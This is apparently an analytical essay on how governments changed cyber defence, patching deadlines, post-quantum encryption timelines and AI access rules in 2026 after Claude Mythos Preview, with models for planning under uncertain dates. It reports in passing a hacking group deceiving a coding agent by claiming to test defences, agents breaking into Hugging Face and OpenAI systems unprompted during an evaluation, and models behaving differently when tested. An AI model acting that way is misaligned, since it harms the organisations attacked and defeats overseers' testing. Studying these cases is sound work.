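In 2026, several governments changed their plans for cyber defence and encryption in the months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Some of these changes were already under way before the announcement, and others had a different cause. AI was one reason the American government demanded faster software repairs from its agencies, and it helped persuade the British government to spend more. Research on quantum computers prompted the year's largest change of date, which was to the American deadline for replacing vulnerable encryption. In several other cases, officials described the threat as more urgent but did not change their dates, rules or budgets.

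### The Mythos sequence, April to July 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected defenders. Two weeks later, *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026* (Jarvis, 2026) cited the model's discoveries and committed the British government to building AI-powered cyber defences on a national scale.

The American government took longer to decide how to respond. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that companies with early access warned officials that the model could endanger critical infrastructure. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do with medicines. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after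 his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models qualify, using a classified capability threshold. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that its section on new models does not authorise compulsory licensing.

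Ten days later, in a letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person without a licence, even one working in the United States, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The department used its existing powers over exports, so it did not need the authority that Trump had declined to give in his order. It had reportedly learned of a way round the models' safeguards, although Anthropic said that the same weakness was common in openly available models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

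On 22 June, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned in a joint statement that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They urged business leaders to install patches faster, deal with unsupported systems and use AI in their defences. They set no deadline, promised no money and acknowledged that the advice was not new. On the day of the statement, Anthropic's strongest models were unavailable in all five countries.

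On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Fable became available again to users abroad on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal, with tighter safeguards.

Rules on access therefore changed faster than anything else. The American government said it was not requiring licences, then imposed one within ten days, and had largely reversed itself less than three weeks later. These decisions changed who could use the models to look for software flaws, but did not fix the flaws themselves.

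### Dates, rules and budgets

The table compares plans before and after the main decisions of the year. It includes plans that moved in the wrong direction or did not move.

| Plan | Before | After | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: repairing the most dangerous flaws in federal systems | Weeks | Three days | Partly AI |
| US: government access to new models | No standing process | Voluntary, up to 30 days before partners | AI |
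| US: replacing encryption on important federal systems | About 2035 for many organisations | End of 2030 for key exchange, end of 2031 for signatures | Quantum computers |
| India: repairing exposed flaws that attackers already use | Emphasis on periodic checks | 12 hours, as guidance | AI |
| UK: making all government bodies resistant to known attacks | 2030 | Government concedes it will miss 2030 | Not AI; conceded in January |
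| UK: publishing a National Cyber Action Plan | End of 2025 | 9 December 2026 | Change of prime minister, then none given |
| UK: national AI cyber defence | Promised in April without a sum | £130 million | AI threats and reliance on foreign technology |
| UK: replacing the highest-priority encryption | Start of 2031 | Unchanged | More urgent after a US warning about AI |
| Australia: patching by government bodies | Existing standard | Unchanged | AI makes the existing standard more important |

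The clearest rule change came from CISA, which oversees the security of America's civilian government networks. On 10 June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to sort flaws by four criteria: whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Agencies must repair a flaw that meets all four within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in.

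The order is stricter for a few flaws and more lenient for many. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, only 1 per cent of flaws fell under the three-day rule, while 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade. Setting deadlines this way is a sensible use of scarce staff if the agency sorts the flaws correctly. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of flaws under active attack, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

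Agencies had 180 days to comply, until 7 December. CISA issued the directive 64 days after Anthropic's announcement, so the full lead time was 64 + 180 = 244 days. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 after about 143 days, which gives a margin of

143 − 244 = −101 days.

Even if CISA had acted on the day of the announcement, the margin would have been −37 days. Agencies had some protection in the meantime, because older directives already required repairs within weeks, and some agencies may have complied early. But CISA, which moved quickly and had legal authority over the agencies, still needed more time than the window allowed.

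AI was one reason for the directive but probably not the only one. CISA warned in its notice that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack, and Trump's order of 2 June had called for such directives within 30 days. CISA issued this one eight days after the order, having discussed the new time limits with several agencies, so it had probably begun work before Trump signed. Slow repairs were an older problem, and they gave CISA reason to change its rules even if AI progress had stopped. According to figures that CISA cited from the telecommunications company Verizon, in 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list of those under attack, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median full repair took 43 days.

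India asked for even faster repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws* reports that on 25 May the country's computer emergency team gave organisations 12 hours to deal with internet-facing flaws that attackers were already using, and cited AI as the reason. But the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) points out that no statutory rule-making power backs the guidance, so the guidance itself does not make it illegal to miss the deadline.

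British ministers were readier to commit money than to set deadlines. In April Jarvis announced £90 million for cyber resilience, which the UK government (2026) said it would spend over three years through existing schemes, or £30 million a year for the whole economy. In October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a larger AI package. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) puts the share for AI cyber defence at £130 million. The October money is plainly linked to AI, and Jarvis linked the April money to it by naming Mythos in the same speech.

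The government's larger plans fell behind schedule. Cyber Exchange's *Government sets out refreshed plans to strengthen public sector cyber security* records that in January, three months before Mythos, ministers conceded they would not make every government organisation resistant to known flaws and attacks by 2030. They allotted £210 million to a new plan for the public sector. A separate plan for the wider economy was due by the end of 2025. Martin (2026), in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reports that it was postponed to July, then to mid-November, then to 9 December. Keir Starmer's resignation as prime minister disrupted the July launch. Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* reports that the plan's only new legal obligation is a ban on some ransom payments, which officials had first developed in 2024.

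The British case suggests that a new capability does not always override ordinary politics. In April, the minister responsible described the threat as faster than any that previous governments had faced, but the plan he promised for the summer came out in December.

Australia's government decided that its existing rules were adequate if agencies followed them. Its *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* warns of a "vulnerability storm". But it also tells agencies that they do not need the most advanced models to stay protected, and refers them to existing patching standards, as iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports. This approach is defensible because attackers mostly use known weaknesses, but Australian auditors have repeatedly found agencies falling short of those standards. Australia also plans to replace its main security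 framework within two years. One reason, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*, is an old complaint that the framework's requirements keep changing.

Military plans changed least. Trump's order gave the Secretary of War 30 days to "prioritize" the defence of the department's computers, but it named no system to replace, set no date for finishing and provided no new money. Such an instruction may matter a good deal inside a department, but outsiders cannot check whether anyone complied. Neither that order nor the encryption order later in June altered the schedule of a submarine, aircraft or missile. Britain's December plan mentions £2.5 billion over four years for offensive cyber operations, or about £625 million a year, which is far more than the sums for defence. Martin does not report that AI was the reason.

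This pattern fits how long each kind of plan takes to change. A patching rule takes weeks to write, and a spending package can go into the next budget. A submarine programme has contracts and shipyards committed for a decade, so its managers would need much stronger evidence before changing it. In 2026, no AI system had produced a sensor that threatened the submarines.

### Why the encryption deadline moved

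On the same day as the Five Eyes statement, Trump signed a second order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). It requires federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption. They have until 31 December 2030 to replace the key exchange methods that let two computers agree on a secret key, and until 31 December 2031 to replace the digital signatures that prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software.

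Key exchange comes first because adversaries can store traffic now and decrypt it later. Forging a signature helps an attacker only while people still trust that kind of signature, so agencies can wait a little longer to replace signatures, provided nobody can break the old ones before agencies finish replacing them.

According to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026), the new deadline is about five years earlier for many organisations. The article attributes the change to recent research showing that a code-breaking quantum computer would need far fewer resources than experts had thought. Google, Cloudflare and other companies had already moved their own targets to 2029 in response.

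Trump's order gives quantum computers as its reason and never mentions AI. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), also refers to quantum technology. Trump had signed an order about AI and cyber security 20 days earlier, so if his advisers had thought AI was about to break encryption, they had no obvious reason to leave it out. AI may have helped some of the quantum researchers, but neither the order nor Ars Technica attributes the change of date to AI.

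The quantum research found that an adversary needs a smaller quantum computer than planners had assumed. It did not produce such a computer, but it showed that planners had misjudged their time margin and that the old deadline had always been riskier than it looked.

*Microsoft Accelerates Quantum-Safe Push with New Timeline* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in July that Microsoft had also brought its dates forward. By October, *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) had collected encryption deadlines from 24 jurisdictions and found that regulators repeatedly chose earlier ones. Many of these commitments are weaker than they sound. A joint call from the G7 countries in September, for example, was guidance without legal force (Ivezic, 2026, *G7 PQC Call to Action*).

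The American order also has limits. It depends on funding from Congress. Its rule for contractors, who would have to comply by the end of 2030, starts as a proposal that officials had until 19 December 2026 to publish. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that NIST, the standards agency, issued instructions on which systems to convert first only at the end of October. By then, four of the 54 months between the order and the first deadline had passed.

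AI became part of the official case for new encryption in December. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that AI developers had privately told the NSA about discoveries affecting current encryption. Agencies in the United States, Britain and Australia, together with eight large technology companies, then called for a faster transition to post-quantum cryptography.

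Britain did not change its deadline after the American warning. In response to the warning, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations with valuable data to act urgently on its existing timetable and aim to finish the most important work by 1 January 2031. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* observes that only the tone and the stated reason had changed. Large technology firms, however, set ambitious new deadlines after the governments' warnings about AI, as Irei (2026) reports in *Tech giants accelerate post-quantum cryptography rollouts*.

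The United States did not cite AI as a reason for its deadline of June. By early December, AI had given governments a new reason to hurry but had not changed the British date. So far, AI has most clearly affected the encryption timetables of private companies. That could still change quickly, since a government needs more than a week to rewrite a national deadline.

The December warning is harder to assess than the quantum research because the discoveries are private. The NSA has a good reason to keep them private, since publishing a way to break codes would help attackers. But a ministry in another country must decide whether to take on years of extra work on the word of an American agency and the companies that informed it.

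An AI discovery could also arrive with less notice than a quantum computer. A better mathematical method for breaking encryption might run on existing computers, so an adversary who found one could start reading messages at once, leaving no time to prepare. Post-quantum encryption would help only if the method did not break it too. Trump's order defines post-quantum encryption as resistant to both quantum and ordinary computers, but mathematicians have not proved that any of these schemes meets that definition. They trust a scheme after many skilled people have tried to break it and failed.

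### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for an additional post-quantum signature standard.

HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The same lattice can be described in many ways, and the signer keeps a simple description secret and publishes a complicated one, which is enough to check a signature but not to create one. To forge signatures, an attacker can try to work out a simple description from the published one, which should take an impossible amount of computing. Cryptographers use the word "attack" for any method that needs less work than the designers claimed, even if no existing computer could carry it out. They take such attacks seriously because attacks tend to improve after the first is found.

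The result exposed no state secrets. HAWK was a candidate, so governments were not relying on it. It is a signature scheme, so a complete break would have let an attacker impersonate people but not read their messages. For key exchange, the American order relies on ML-KEM. That standard also uses lattices, but its security depends on a different problem, recovering a key from a large set of equations with small errors added. The attack did not break ML-KEM or the older methods that most of the internet still uses. In December, governments were still telling everyone to adopt the new standards, which they would probably not have done if they thought the July attack extended to those standards.

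The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of how to break codes. Organisations are already replacing their encryption, and standards bodies are comparing schemes built on different mathematical problems. If AI finds a weakness in a candidate now, the standards body can reject it. If AI found the same weakness ten years later, after manufacturers had built the scheme into cars, bank cards and satellites, every owner would have to replace it. In the best case, Green expects the surviving schemes to deserve more confidence than they would have otherwise.

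This is persuasive for signatures, where the choice of additional standards is still open, but less so for key exchange. NIST settled on ML-KEM in 2024, before AI could seriously test it, and agencies are already installing it. The December discoveries are a reason to leave the old encryption sooner, but moving faster leaves less time to find out whether AI can break the new encryption before everyone depends on it. Engineers can reduce this risk by combining an old and a new method for key exchange, so that an attacker has to break both.

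Green's optimism also depends on a broader condition, that AI does not undermine all the hard problems at once. He mentions Minicrypt, an imaginary world described by the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, where some calculations are still easy to do and hard to reverse. Signatures therefore work, and two people who already share a key can write to each other in secret, but strangers cannot safely agree on a key over an open line. A foreign ministry would have to send keys to its embassies by courier, as ministries did before the 1970s, and online shopping would need something similar. A post-quantum deadline would not help, because there would be no suitable replacement to install.

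### How long a state secret can last

A government that encrypts a message today is making a prediction about codebreaking decades ahead. Suppose it has secrets that must last 25 years. Any message sent less than 25 years before adversaries break the encryption will become readable while it still matters, if somebody has kept a copy. By Mosca's inequality, the span of exposed traffic is

25 + (year the replacement is finished) − (year the encryption is broken).

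The table applies this to four illustrative cases, counting from the end of each year.

| Old encryption broken | Replacement finished | Exposed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2035 | 25 years, 2011 to 2035 |
| 2035 | 2030 | 20 years, 2011 to 2030 |
| 2030 | 2030 | 25 years, 2006 to 2030 |
| 2028 | 2030 | 27 years, 2004 to 2030 |

Finishing five years earlier protects five years of messages, only a fifth of the total. Governments cannot protect messages that adversaries have already copied. If AI or quantum research also lets adversaries break the encryption five years earlier, the gain disappears. In the last row, the encryption fails two years before the replacement is ready, and during that time adversaries can read new messages as they arrive and forge signatures.

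The damage would probably be smaller than these spans suggest. An adversary must have intercepted the right traffic and paid to store it, and most old messages are of little interest. Few 20-year-old secrets are still as valuable as when they were new, although the design of a nuclear weapon or the name of an informant may be exceptions.

Some of the longest-lived secrets fall outside the new American deadline of 2030. The order directs agencies to leave national security systems, which handle classified and military information, off their lists of systems to convert. For these, it calls only for an annual progress report from the director of the NSA. National security systems may still be ahead of civilian ones, since the NSA has long pressed their owners to change.

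Hackers can also steal a secret without breaking its encryption. Encryption protects a message in transit, but the recipient has to be able to read it, and so can an intruder on an unpatched machine at either end. The same models that find software flaws therefore shorten the expected life of a secret even if the encryption holds. A ministry could meet the 2030 deadline and still have its files stolen through a flaw it should have fixed within three days.

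A government that expects to keep a submarine's weakness secret for 30 years can put off the repair until the next refit. If it thinks the secret may last only five, the repair becomes urgent, even though the enemy's sensors have not improved. The government could plan for its secrets to last less time, keep less of its sensitive material on connected networks and design systems to stay safe when an enemy knows how they work. Cryptographers have long designed codes this way, but navies have found it harder to do with submarines.

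### States that depend on another government's models

For most countries, the June withdrawal was more disturbing than the model. Woodward and Rogoyski reported in August that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. The 50 top-ranked general-purpose models all come from those two countries. Companies in Paris or Nairobi mostly use them through American firms' services, and in June they learned that Washington could end those services without notice, even for allies. The French president warned that Europeans could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

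Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a dependent state may lose the best models for defence while its attackers keep them. In 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. The group told the model that it was testing defences, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group used an ordinary commercial service, and a rule based on nationality is hard to enforce against users who lie about who they are.

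Dependence adds a delay that the state does not control. Its time margin becomes

preparation window − (wait for access + interruptions + time to complete the defence).

Suppose an electricity company needs 100 days with a leading model to find and repair flaws in its systems, and the window is 143 days, as it was for GLM-5.3. If the company has access from the first day, the margin is +43 days. If it must wait 60 days for permission, the margin falls to −17 days, and a further 19-day interruption reduces it to −36 days.

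Few states can afford the obvious remedy, which is to build a frontier model at home. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion to train one leading model in late 2027, with the price rising every year. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, yet it still uses American chips and has accepted American limits on its cooperation with China. The computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a smaller state can afford to copy an older model, but by then attackers have a better one.

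Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such states aim for more modest kinds of independence. A country could run capable open-weight models on its own machines for government and critical infrastructure, at a cost of tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It could adapt the models to its language for a few million dollars each, and spend tens of millions a year on staff to test and operate them. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiating guarantees of access with the producing states and sharing facilities with neighbours.

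Open-weight models offer good protection against another government's decisions, because nobody can switch off a copy a ministry already holds. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that future copies may be harder to get, since in July American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. They advise states to keep lawfully obtained weights and the machines to run them. The open-weight models released since August strengthen the case for doing so, because they are much closer to Mythos at hacking than earlier ones.

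The same fallback cannot give a state a head start, because an open-weight model reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. A government that waits for one can begin its AI-assisted search for flaws only when attackers can begin theirs. Only early access to a closed model lets a defender use the capability before attackers have it, and that access depends on the company and on the US or Chinese government. This is the strongest argument for the negotiated guarantees, but it may also make them hard to obtain, because a producing state gains influence by keeping them scarce.

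A state's dependence on foreign frontier models matters less for security work that doesn't need them. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that the danger is mostly in the future, since basic failures such as unpatched systems and default passwords still account for most successful break-ins. Australia bases its advice to its agencies on the same judgement. A state without access to frontier models can still isolate its control systems, replace unsupported software and install patches promptly, including patches for flaws that foreign companies found with models it is not allowed to use.

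Allies may not trust a guarantee even if they get one. The United States deliberately degraded its civilian satellite navigation signal until 2000 and kept the power to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, despite decades of alliance, paid for its own system, Galileo. Britain's AI spending in October suggests a similar worry, though the budget is much smaller. Stan reports a minister's explanation that the country could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The £130 million for AI cyber defence is far too little to train a series of frontier models, but it is about what Woodward and Rogoyski think a country needs to run someone else's models on its own machines.

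## How to plan when the date is unknown

Britain can spend £130 million on AI cyber defence without knowing when the worst attacks will come, because it loses little if they come late. A new class of submarine costs far more and takes over a decade to build, so a government that gets the date wrong either wastes a lot of money or finishes too late. Forecasts don't help much with the date, since most experts who predicted when AI would match a team of virologists were wrong by about five years or more.

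### Assuming the shorter date, or ignoring the date

In their RAND report on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people), Sarma and colleagues argue that security policy should respond to what a model has shown it can do, even if hardly anyone uses it yet. Where plausible dates differ, they say security planners should assume the earlier one, because a state that is unprepared for a dangerous capability loses far more than one that builds testing facilities too early.

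OpenAI plans its own safeguards in much this way, preparing as though each new model could reach the level of hacking ability the company calls "High". A model at that level can build working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with a stealthy break-in at a company or industrial plant. If the model falls short, OpenAI has done some unnecessary testing and prepared some safeguards early.

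A government cannot wait for a new AI capability to be demonstrated before it starts on defences that take a long time to build, because it may then have only months to prepare, as was the case after Claude Mythos Preview. It has to start them based on a forecast, so the date it chooses to plan for matters a great deal.

The reason for assuming the shorter date also covers fewer cases than the rule does, because testing facilities are cheap but many defences are not. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that appeals to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. They also say that people underestimate the harm from overreaction because it is spread out and slow to appear, and because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

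Pruet and colleagues argue that the date hardly matters. They write that much of the dispute about when far more capable AI will arrive is now over whether it will take two years or ten, and that both are very short compared with the time it takes to change the institutions of international security. Encryption shows how slow such changes can be. In 1994, Peter Shor published a method by which a quantum computer could break common codes. NIST announced a competition to design replacements about 20 years later, and federal agencies have until the end of 2030, 36 years after Shor's warning, to finish the most urgent part of the change.

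The table tests the argument on four defences. The lead times for the patching rule and the submarine are real figures from earlier examples, and the other two are illustrative.

| Defence | Lead time | Margin if the threat is 2 years away | Margin if it is 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching rule for federal agencies | 0.7 years | +1.3 years | +9.3 years |
| Stockpile of protective equipment | 3 years | −1 year | +7 years |
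| Replacing encryption | 7 years | −5 years | +3 years |
| First submarine of a new class | 11 years | −9 years | −1 year |

The dispute matters little for the patching rule, which agencies can finish in time either way, or for the submarine, which will be late regardless, but it matters a good deal for the stockpile and the encryption. If the threat is ten years away, the government can wait seven years before starting the stockpile and may get better equipment for its money. If the threat is two years away, the government is already late and should spend more on measures it can finish sooner.

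Pruet and colleagues are right that governments should start reforming slow institutions before forecasters agree. They worry that uncertainty is already causing inaction and may have produced a period of "false stability". But an official who has to choose between a stockpile and a quicker option still needs some estimate of the date.

### When an early start pays

Suppose a government can start a defence today or wait until an AI model demonstrates the dangerous ability. Waiting goes wrong if adversaries get the ability within the lead time, counted from the demonstration. Let p be the chance of that, D the damage that an early start would then prevent, and C the cost of the defence. Starting today pays if

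p × D > C.

The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Cheap, quick defence | Expensive, slow defence |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 6 months | 4 years |
| Cost (C) | $20 million | $6 billion |
| Chance that the threat arrives within the lead time (p) | 5 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Damage prevented (D) | $1 billion | $15 billion |
| Expected damage prevented (p × D) | $50 million | $3 billion |
| Better choice | Start now | Wait |

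The slow defence would prevent 60 times as much expected damage as the quick one but costs 300 times as much. The break-even value of p is C divided by D, which is 2 per cent for the quick defence and 40 per cent for the slow one. People who disagree widely about AI can therefore still agree on the quick defence, as long as they all think p is above 2 per cent. They don't have to settle on an exact probability, which Kapoor and Narayanan think nobody can justify.

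A government that assumed the shorter date would treat p as close to 1 and buy both defences. The first would be worth buying, but the second would cost $6 billion and prevent an expected $3 billion of damage. The RAND rule is therefore sound for measures as cheap as the testing facilities that Sarma and colleagues use to justify it, but risky for large construction projects.

How much to spend on a defence depends on the damage it would prevent as well as the probability of the disaster. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control over AI a national priority. That chance may justify research and monitoring, but it would justify a $6 billion defence only if the defence would prevent more than $120 billion of damage in the worst case.

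The simple test slightly favours waiting because it counts the whole cost of the defence as a saving, even though a government that waits will still have to pay for the defence if the threat appears. If the government always paid in those cases, the break-even chance for the slow defence would fall from 40 to about 29 per cent. The answer in the table would stay the same, but a government that put p at 35 per cent should start now.

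Better information can make waiting right even when the danger looks serious. Suppose new evidence raises p for the slow defence to 50 per cent. Starting now would prevent an expected $7.5 billion of damage, more than the $6 billion cost. But suppose also that a year-long study, perhaps of how much AI really speeds up undersea sensing, will show whether the threat is coming. The government could wait and build only if it is. Let r be the chance that a year's delay then makes the defence too late. The expected cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, is

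0.5 × (6 + 15r) = 3 + 7.5r.

This is less than 6 if r is below 40 per cent. A year's delay is unlikely to be that dangerous when the threat is probably a decade away, so the government should wait for the study. If nobody is doing the study, the government will face the same choice next year with a year less to prepare.

The government may also be able to pay for only the first part of the defence at first. Suppose design work and permits take the first year and cost $300 million of the $6 billion. The government can pay for them while the study runs and commit the remaining $5.7 billion only if the threat is real. If the chance of that is 50%, the expected cost is 0.3 + 0.5 × 5.7 = $3.15 billion, and the defence is not delayed. Many slow projects start with a cheap stage like this, so governments seldom have to choose between funding the whole project and funding nothing.

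In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) similarly separates cheap measures from costly ones. If quick, cheap measures can remove most of a risk, developers and governments should take them as soon as the risk is even somewhat plausible. Karnofsky would reserve formal "if-then commitments", which are promises to act once a model has a stated ability, for measures that are costly or need long preparation.

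### Indicators and triggers

A government that decides to wait needs a way to tell when to stop waiting. Intelligence agencies have a method for this called indications and warning. Analysts list in advance the signs that would come before an attack, then watch for them. The Institute for Security and Technology distinguishes indicators, the signs analysts expect in theory, from indications, the documented cases of those signs.

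In May 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed using the method for AI. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino recommended that the director of national intelligence work with the national cyber director and the government's AI testers at CAISI to develop measures of when frontier models are approaching a dangerous level. Each measure would have a response decided in advance, such as stronger export controls or more spending on automated defence. They left the choice of measures and thresholds to the agencies.

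A trigger to protect water companies might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Successful attacks by the best closed model on a simulated water company whose staff are watching the network, out of 20 attempts each month |
| Threshold | 4 successes |
| Response | Release money that legislators have already approved, and cut the most exposed companies' control systems off from the internet within four months |
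| Expiry | After 12 months, unless the government renews the trigger with a new test |

Testers would use a closed model because open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones four to seven months later, which gives the water companies about that long to prepare. The threshold of four successes allows for luck. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time on average would reach it in about 89 per cent of monthly tests, while one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would reach it in about 13 per cent. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous models but set off more false alarms. The expiry date forces officials to replace the test before it becomes outdated. Sarma and colleagues say that models often score near the maximum on leading benchmarks within two years of a benchmark's release.

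The trigger could fail if the test saturates. Once every new model gets 20 out of 20, the test cannot distinguish a model that barely completes the simulation from one that could break into any water company in the country. Karnofsky says an easy test is reassuring only while models fail it. He proposes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Testers can start with a test that is easier to run and that any dangerous model would have to pass, then run the hard test only on models that pass the first. If a model passes the hard test too, developers should assume it is dangerous. The laboratory trial of novices, a partial version of a limit eval, showed that such tests take time.

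The trigger would also miss a model that outsiders never test. Developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and Rosen and Covino note that the government's testing agreements seem to cover only models meant for release. Before the trigger fired, a spy could steal an internal model, or the model could do harm by itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, though nobody had told them to target it, and that they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

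Ability could also jump between tests, as it did in the roughly ten weeks between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The water companies need four months to respond, and the shortest recent lag is also four months, so they have no time to spare. If a model becomes dangerous the day after a monthly test, their response would finish a month late. With tests every six months, it could finish six months late. More frequent tests help, but a faster response would help more. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and if a model behaves differently during tests, even frequent testing could give misleading results.

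Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic triggers work in politics. AI has passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. When a model crosses a threshold, people argue about what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could have foreseen. Sarma and colleagues would use triggers to start a review of a plan instead of carrying it out. A government might review its assumptions if AI could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it did more than half of AI research. The second trigger would be hard to use without developers' cooperation, because outsiders cannot easily see how much research AI is doing.

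How automatic a trigger should be depends on how easily the government can reverse the response. The water companies lose little if a false alarm makes them isolate their control systems, so officials can make that trigger automatic. Without an automatic trigger, officials might keep the old plan, as the American chiefs of staff did in September 1950. Export controls can damage an industry and provoke a rival, so a person should review the evidence before deciding on them. Rosen and Covino also propose a council that would quickly bring in outside experts when an AI incident passed a set level of severity, and this council could make that decision.

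### What haste can cost

A government with no plan may overreact when a threat arrives. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect civilian agencies that lack expertise to leave the decisions to intelligence agencies and the military, which know their own fields well but tend to favour secrecy and central control. They see the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June as an early example of an arbitrary process. A company might get through such a process because of good relations with officials rather than a safe product.

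They also warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials deal with the risks they happen to see and miss the ones that developers hide. If a company reports that its model has a dangerous biological ability and the government bans the model, the next company has a reason to keep quiet, and the government loses the early warning its triggers depend on. A fixed process, with known consequences and a legal duty to report, would give companies less reason to hide what they find.

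A short delay before releasing an open-weight model or selling advanced chips abroad keeps the government's options open, because neither step can be reversed. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think chip sales could be especially harmful if computing power becomes scarce and the armed forces need it. But they add that panicking officials might keep more chips at home than the country has the land or electricity to use, which would alienate allies without any benefit.

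Hurried repairs can break the systems they are meant to protect. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a week in November when failures hit Microsoft, the American air traffic network, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. On 17 November, an NSA network for classified communications went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed repairs made after AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. He said some systems did "not come back up" after the patches.

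There is little evidence for a wider pattern. The NSA said only that its network had failed during routine maintenance. That is consistent with Clayton's account, since organisations often install patches during maintenance. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks also linked outages to hurried repairs, but JPMorgan publicly blamed a software bug. Microsoft traced its failure to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and did not say what the fix was for. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that attackers had caused them.

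Even one such outage is a reason to count the risk of failure against a quick defence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, reports a similar warning from former security officials that careless repairs made under pressure increase the risk of downtime. Suppose a week of testing cuts the chance that a patch disables a system from 5 to 1 per cent, and an outage costs $10 million. The testing saves an expected $400,000. If attackers have a 2 per cent chance of breaking into the unpatched system that week and a break-in costs $50 million, the delay costs an expected $1 million, so the owner should install the patch at once. For a machine with no internet connection, the chance of a break-in might be 0.1 per cent and the expected cost $50,000, so the owner should test first.

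The American rule that sets a three-day repair deadline for agencies follows the same logic, because it applies only to the most dangerous flaws. OpenAI advised in an August letter that where a patch would disrupt an essential service, the owner should put other protections around the system and check that they work. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wants defenders to move at "turbo speed", but in *The Defender's Window* he also lists safe patching among the controls that will matter more than ever. OpenAI sells AI tools for this work and gains from the urgency, but its advice about other protections applies whichever tools a company buys.

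### Measures that do and do not need a date

Sarma and colleagues separate investments useful in every scenario from strategies that make sense only on a particular timeline. The investments include technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track their progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. Sceptics and people who fear a countdown can both support independent testing, because it may show that a model is less dangerous than its developer says, and it shows when a countdown has begun.

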